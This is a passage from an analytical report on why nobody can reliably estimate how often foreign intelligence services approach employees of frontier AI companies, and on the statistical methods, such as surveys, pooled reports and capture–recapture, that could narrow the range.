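The main reply to the sceptics is that vendors and former officials may know things that outsiders don't. A screening company could learn about real approaches from its clients and be bound by contract to keep them secret. Steinman could have started a security company because of what he had seen in government, rather than inventing claims to help the business. Companies with a commercial interest can also publish good evidence. Proofpoint sells security, but it described how hackers had impersonated an Anthropic employee in enough detail for other specialists to assess its work. Strider and Steinman could remove much of the doubt about their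 claims by publishing even one anonymised case.

Employees also have good reason to stay anonymous. An engineer who talks to a reporter may break a confidentiality agreement, and Aschenbrenner's dismissal, whatever the reason for it, would make colleagues more cautious. Someone who describes an approach under their own name may also attract suspicion, especially if they come from the country behind it. We would expect most accounts from staff to be anonymous even if all of them were true, so anonymity alone is very weak evidence against them.

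A financial interest weakens a claim as evidence but doesn't refute it, as sceptics sometimes assume. A man who sells security would probably warn of spies whether or not there were any, so his warning should barely change anyone's mind in either direction. Someone who decides to ignore Steinman's bet should therefore return to whatever they thought before hearing it, and not treat his financial interest as evidence that OpenAI is safe.

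## Why can nobody say how common approaches are?

Estimating how common approaches are requires a base rate, which is the number of staff at frontier AI companies whom foreign intelligence services approached in a given year, divided by the number at risk that year. Neither number is public, and both depend on definitions that nobody has settled.

The number of people at risk depends on whom foreign services would want to approach. If, to use invented figures, they approach 20 people in a year at a company with 5,000 employees, the rate is 0.4%. If all 20 belong to a group of 500 who know how the latest model was trained, the rate is 4% for that group and zero for the other 4,500 employees. A company may publish its total headcount, but outsiders don't know how many of its staff hold secrets worth stealing. Contractors and former employees complicate the count further, since an engineer who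 resigns still remembers which experiments failed.

The number of people approached depends even more on what counts as an approach. Suppose a foreign service sends connection requests to 400 of a company's 5,000 employees. Sixty accept, ten of those receive an offer of paid work, and two are eventually asked for something secret. The rate could then be 8%, 1.2%, 0.2% or 0.04%, depending on which step is counted. The British and German counts of people approached through fake profiles leave unclear which step they used.

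It also matters who made the contact. *National Security*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, discusses what the FBI calls "non-traditional intelligence collectors", people such as students and researchers who gather sensitive information for a foreign entity although intelligence is not their main profession. The FBI says they work independently of intelligence organisations. If so, a visiting researcher who questions an engineer on behalf of a foreign ministry is not making an intelligence approach in the sense used here, but the engineer would have no way of knowing that.

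### From approaches to public cases

Most approaches will never become public, because several things have to happen first. The target has to notice something odd and report it, someone has to trace the contact to a foreign state, and someone has to disclose the result. The expected number of public cases is therefore:

public cases = approaches × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(attributed) × P(made public)

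Each P is a probability that applies only to the approaches that got through the step before. For example, P(reported) is the share of noticed approaches that the target reports. Nobody has measured any of these four probabilities for AI staff, so both sets of values below are invented.

| Step | Question | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Does the target suspect anything? | 0.5 | 0.8 |
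| Reported | Does a suspicious target tell the company or the authorities? | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Attributed | Does anyone link the reported contact to a foreign state? | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Made public | Does the attributed case come out? | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| All four | How many approaches become public? | 0.002, or one in 500 | 0.064, or about one in 16 |

Three public cases would imply about 1,500 approaches with the first set of values and about 47 with the second. Neither set is absurd. No probability differs between them by more than a factor of four, but the differences multiply, so the estimates differ by a factor of 32.

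No public case clearly passes all four tests, but that is hard to interpret. With the first set of values, an approach has a 99.8% chance of staying hidden, so even after 500 approaches there would be a 37% chance that the public had heard of none. With the second set, that chance would be only about 4% after 50 approaches. Whether the lack of cases is evidence that approaches are rare therefore depends on whether targets usually notice and report them, and whether governments usually trace and disclose them. Recent approaches have also had less time to become public.

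The FBI's experience with universities offers some evidence of why cases go unrecorded. FBI officials told GAO that they rely on tips from universities to identify possible collectors, but that universities may not want to seem to be "turning over" their students. An AI company might be just as reluctant to give the FBI the name of an engineer's friend. The officials also said that collectors are hard to identify and investigate because they may not break any law until they pass information abroad.

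Matthew Redding works for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that helps protect contractors' classified work. He said the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, according to Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. That would be about 730 cases a year nationwide, far more than the Justice Department prosecutes in public. Some of those investigations presumably find nothing, so the gap doesn't measure how many real cases stay secret.

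The formula also leaves out approaches that the target never noticed. An intelligence agency may discover one by intercepting messages or watching a suspected officer, as US officials reportedly did with Alice Huang. A fuller calculation would add these cases with their own probabilities, which outsiders know even less about.

Successful approaches are the least likely to become public. An engineer who turned down a strange offer can tell the security team without incriminating themselves. One who took the money would have to confess, and one who never realised whom a consultant worked for wouldn't know there was anything to report. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 450 failed approaches, each with a 1 in 100 chance of becoming public, and 50 successful ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The public would hear of four or five failures and most likely no successes, and might conclude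 that AI staff always refuse, although one approach in ten had worked. The main exception is a recruit who leaves traces in the company's logs, as Abouammo did at Twitter.

A similar bias affects claims about how spies make contact. Nurettin Akcay, a Turkish academic who took a doctorate in Shanghai, told TRT World's *The inside 'job'* that almost "all foreign targets" are now recruited through online platforms. He cited US Justice Department cases from 2015 to 2023, saying most first contacts came through LinkedIn or similar sites. He may be right about the trend, but online messages give prosecutors a written record, unlike a chat in a hotel bar. Court cases would therefore overstate the share of online approaches even if spies used both methods equally.

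### Why counting suspicions gives too high a number

Counting every message that staff find suspicious would overstate the number of approaches. Suppose employees of AI companies receive 10,000 messages from recruiters in a year, ten of them sent by spies. Even if staff flag 90% of the spies' messages and only 2% of the others, they will flag about 209 messages, nine of them from spies.

They will flag nine of the ten real approaches and 2% of the 9,990 innocent messages, which is about 200. Only about 4% of the roughly 209 flagged messages will have come from spies. Someone who counted every flagged message as an approach would report about 21 times the true number.

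Bayes' theorem expresses this calculation as a general rule. The probability that a flagged message came from a spy equals the probability that a message is both from a spy and flagged, divided by the probability that any message is flagged:

P(spy, given a flag) = (0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

The result depends heavily on the base rate of 0.001, or ten spy messages in 10,000. If spies had sent 100 of the messages, about 31% of the flagged ones would be real approaches, but if they had sent only one, less than 0.5% would be. So a security team can't tell how seriously to take a typical flag without knowing roughly how common approaches are, which is what it hoped to learn by counting flags.

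In principle the team could subtract the false alarms it expects. If it knew that staff wrongly flag exactly 2% of innocent messages, it could subtract about 200 from 209 and get the right answer. But nobody knows the rate that precisely, and if the team believed it was 2.1%, it would expect 210 false alarms and conclude that there had been no approaches.

Many suspected approaches can never be confirmed or ruled out. An Indian media professional told TRT World that a "global expert network company" had contacted him on LinkedIn and offered $300 an hour for a project on how people perceive brands. He felt something was off and declined, but accepted that the offer could have been legitimate. Someone counting approaches would not know whether to include his case.

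### What the Pentagon's contractor figures count

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) publishes the best-known American figures on suspicious contacts. Companies and universities that do classified work report possible attempts to obtain protected information to it, and its analysts decide which ones probably involved a foreign entity. On 17 September 2026, DCSA announced a new annual report on foreign efforts to exploit experts and business ties, according to Targeted News Service.

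That report covers fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. IANS gives its main figures alongside those from the previous report:

| | Previous report | 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-contact reports | About 32,000 | More than 22,000 | Down by about 31% |
| Incidents DCSA identified | More than 2,700 | Roughly 2,900 | Up by about 7% |
| Incidents per 100 reports | About 8 | About 13 | |

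The first row could be read as showing that foreign spying on contractors fell by almost a third, and the second as showing that it grew. The totals fit several explanations. Contractors may have stopped sending in trivial reports, so that a larger share of the rest proved serious. DCSA's analysts, with 10,000 fewer reports to read, may have examined each more carefully. Foreign services may also have made more attempts while contractors grew tired of reporting them.

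DCSA officials have given different figures for serious cases. The agency's director, David Cattler, told a conference in August 2025 that contractors had sent more than 32,000 reports the year before, of which 3,000 to 4,000 were considered serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Redding said the agency distilled 30,000 contacts a year into "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity". The published figure for identified incidents was about 2,700. "Serious", "credible" and "identified" may refer to different stages of review, or the officials may have been speaking loosely. Either way, the gap between their figures is much larger than the rise from 2,700 to 2,900.

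Older figures are even harder to compare. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* for fiscal 2018 counts 6,026 suspicious-contact reports, but DCSA used that term only for reports that indicated at least an even chance of a real attempt to obtain protected information or compromise an employee. For fiscal 2021, HSToday, a homeland security news site, gives nearly 24,000, which includes every report the contractors sent in. Because DCSA changed what it was counting, the 6,026 can't be soundly compared with the later 32,000, which is about five times as many, or with the 2,700 incidents, which is less than half as many.

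Some of the reported incidents are also not approaches to employees. In January 2026, DCSA (2026) said that the most common method in its previous report was sending résumés to cleared companies, which made up 28% of reported attempts. In those cases, an outsider is trying to get in. Another 21% involved paid consultations or other requests to experts, which is much closer to what a fake recruiter would do to an AI engineer. If the percentages refer to the roughly 2,700 identified incidents, about 570 were of this kind. The technologies most in demand included aeronautic systems and software, and DCSA's announcement did not list AI separately.

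These figures cover cleared contractors and universities. A frontier AI company with the right clearance would also have to report, but the figures wouldn't show its reports separately. The closest anyone can get to a base rate is one identified incident a year for every four or five of the roughly 13,000 cleared facilities. A facility can be a small workshop or a huge aircraft plant, so this rate can't be used to estimate the risk to one engineer.

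Federal rules require cleared contractors to report suspicious contacts, so approaches to them should be the easiest to count. But in *Targeting U.S. Technologies* for fiscal 2021, DCSA acknowledged that it "cannot estimate" how much foreign targeting goes unnoticed or unreported by contractors. It therefore did not know the formula's first two probabilities, even for people with a legal duty to report. AI staff without clearances have no such duty, so their employers probably know less.

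The agency's resources could also affect the totals. GAO found in another report that DCSA carries out less than 40% of the facility inspections it is supposed to, and that its computer system lacks the analytic tools to identify risks and regional trends easily. Inspecting a facility is different from assessing a suspicious email, so this does not show that the incident figures are wrong. But an agency short of staff and software may well miss patterns that a better-equipped one would find.

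### How a warning can raise the count

When DCSA published the January findings, it launched a campaign called "Your Work is Their Target" and urged employers to have staff file more suspicious-contact reports. The campaign began after fiscal 2025 ended, so it can't have affected the latest figures, but it could easily raise the next ones.

Suppose that foreign services approach 100 people at a company every year and that 20 of them report it. The company then runs a training course, and the following year 60 out of 100 report it. Reports have tripled, although the number of approaches hasn't changed. The course will probably also make staff report more innocent messages, which raises the total further. An outsider who didn't know about the course would think espionage had suddenly increased.

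IANS reported that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued advice that included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. This advice may partly explain the Google security employee's estimate that suspected honey-trap incidents had nearly doubled.

Publicity can also lower the count. Someone who has just read about a colleague's arrest may keep quiet for fear of coming under suspicion. If spies read that companies warn staff about LinkedIn, they may switch to methods staff are less likely to recognise. Reports would then fall, and the companies might think the warnings had worked.

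### What surveys have found

A survey can find people who noticed an approach but never reported it. For the most relevant academic survey, *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, Button, Shepherd and Jung surveyed 2,000 British professionals who use social media for work. They wrote that they had found no earlier research on fake profiles as a means of recruitment.

About a quarter of the respondents were ill-prepared to use social media professionally because they often accepted risky connection requests, according to TRT World. People who preferred contacts with a background like their own tended to reject suspicious profiles, while those who readily formed ties with different kinds of people were more likely to accept them. That could matter at AI companies, where teams are international and many researchers depend on contacts elsewhere, but the study did not cover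 AI staff.

The survey measured how people respond to risky requests, which are only the first step in recruitment. If the 2,000 were a random sample, the margin of error on a quarter would be only about two percentage points either way. The survey did not establish how many requests came from spies, how many led to a conversation, or whether anyone gave away a secret. A quarter of professionals could be careless about connections whether real approaches were rare or common. The University of Portsmouth survey that the British government cited in 2022 has the same limitation.

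Mark Button, the lead author, has warned more broadly that "everyone is a potential target", in the University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause*. He also told TRT World he would expect spies to get much further now than 20 years ago, because LinkedIn makes the right people so easy to find. Both remarks are reasonable, but neither measures how common approaches are.

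### What could narrow the range

The simplest improvement would be an anonymous survey asking AI staff about things they can observe, such as whether a stranger offered money for a report, refused to name a client or asked about unpublished work. Researchers could then decide which combinations of answers to count, and publish the results for several definitions of an approach. Asking only whether a spy had approached them could produce many false reports. Suppose 2,000 people answered and foreign services had approached 20 of them. If all 20 said yes, but so did 3% of the others because they had mistaken a pushy headhunter for a spy, the survey would find 79 approaches instead of 20.

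People who gave something away might lie even in an anonymous survey. Researchers sometimes deal with this by asking each person to toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular yes is an admission or a result of the coin. Among 1,000 people, about 500 would say yes because of the coin. If 520 said yes, the extra 20 would have come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, suggesting a rate of 4%. But 1,000 tosses can easily produce 20 extra heads by luck. Measuring something this rare would take a far larger survey, and there may not be enough AI researchers to fill one.

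Companies could also pool their reports through an organisation they all trust. One odd message to an Anthropic engineer means little, but it would be worth investigating if engineers at Google and OpenAI received messages from the same profile that week. The companies would have to agree on what counts as an approach and remove duplicates, and the total would still omit approaches that staff don't report. A company could estimate the share that staff report by sending them harmless test messages from an invented recruiter. If they reported 30 out of 100, and the company had confirmed 12 real approaches through staff reports, the true number might be about 40. This estimate assumes that the test messages are as convincing as a spy's. Staff may also resent being tricked.

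LinkedIn and similar platforms could see approaches that the targets ignored or failed to notice. In ITPro's *MI5 warns of foreign agents using LinkedIn to steal information*, LinkedIn said it removes fake accounts using its own findings and information from government agencies, among other sources. A useful figure would be the number of users who listed a frontier AI company as their employer and received a message from an account that LinkedIn later linked to a state. The total number of removed accounts would not help much, because an account may have messaged anywhere from zero to a thousand people. A count of users contacted would still miss approaches made in person and by fake profiles that escaped detection, and LinkedIn can't easily follow a conversation once it moves to WhatsApp.

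Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They might catch and mark 60 fish in a lake, release them, and later catch 40, of which 12 have marks. Since 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 30% of all the fish, so the lake holds about 200.

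The same arithmetic would work for people. Suppose the companies list 60 employees who reported approaches, LinkedIn lists 40 employees whom state-linked accounts contacted, and 12 names are on both lists. The estimate is 60 × 40 ÷ 12, or 200 people approached. The two lists contain 88 different names, so another 112 people would be on neither. The companies and LinkedIn could find matches by comparing coded identifiers, without showing each other the names.

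The estimate is reliable only if both lists cover the same staff and the same period, the names are matched correctly, and everyone listed received a real approach. If 30 of the 60 employees on the companies' list had only heard from headhunters, and none of those 30 was on LinkedIn's list, the right estimate would be 100 rather than 200. Chance also matters when the overlap is this small. Nine shared names would have given an estimate of 267, and fifteen would have given 160.

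The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. That would be difficult to arrange. If a company tells LinkedIn about every suspicious profile, the same people will appear on both lists, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. A list from the FBI would have the same problem if the bureau depends on companies for tips, as it does on universities. If one list contained mostly online contacts and the other mostly meetings at conferences, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. A third list would help researchers detect some of these connections.

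Even with more lists, researchers could not estimate how many people were approached but had no chance of appearing on any of them. For example, an engineer who met a consultant through a friend, enjoyed their dinners together and never suspected anything would not be on the company's list or LinkedIn's.
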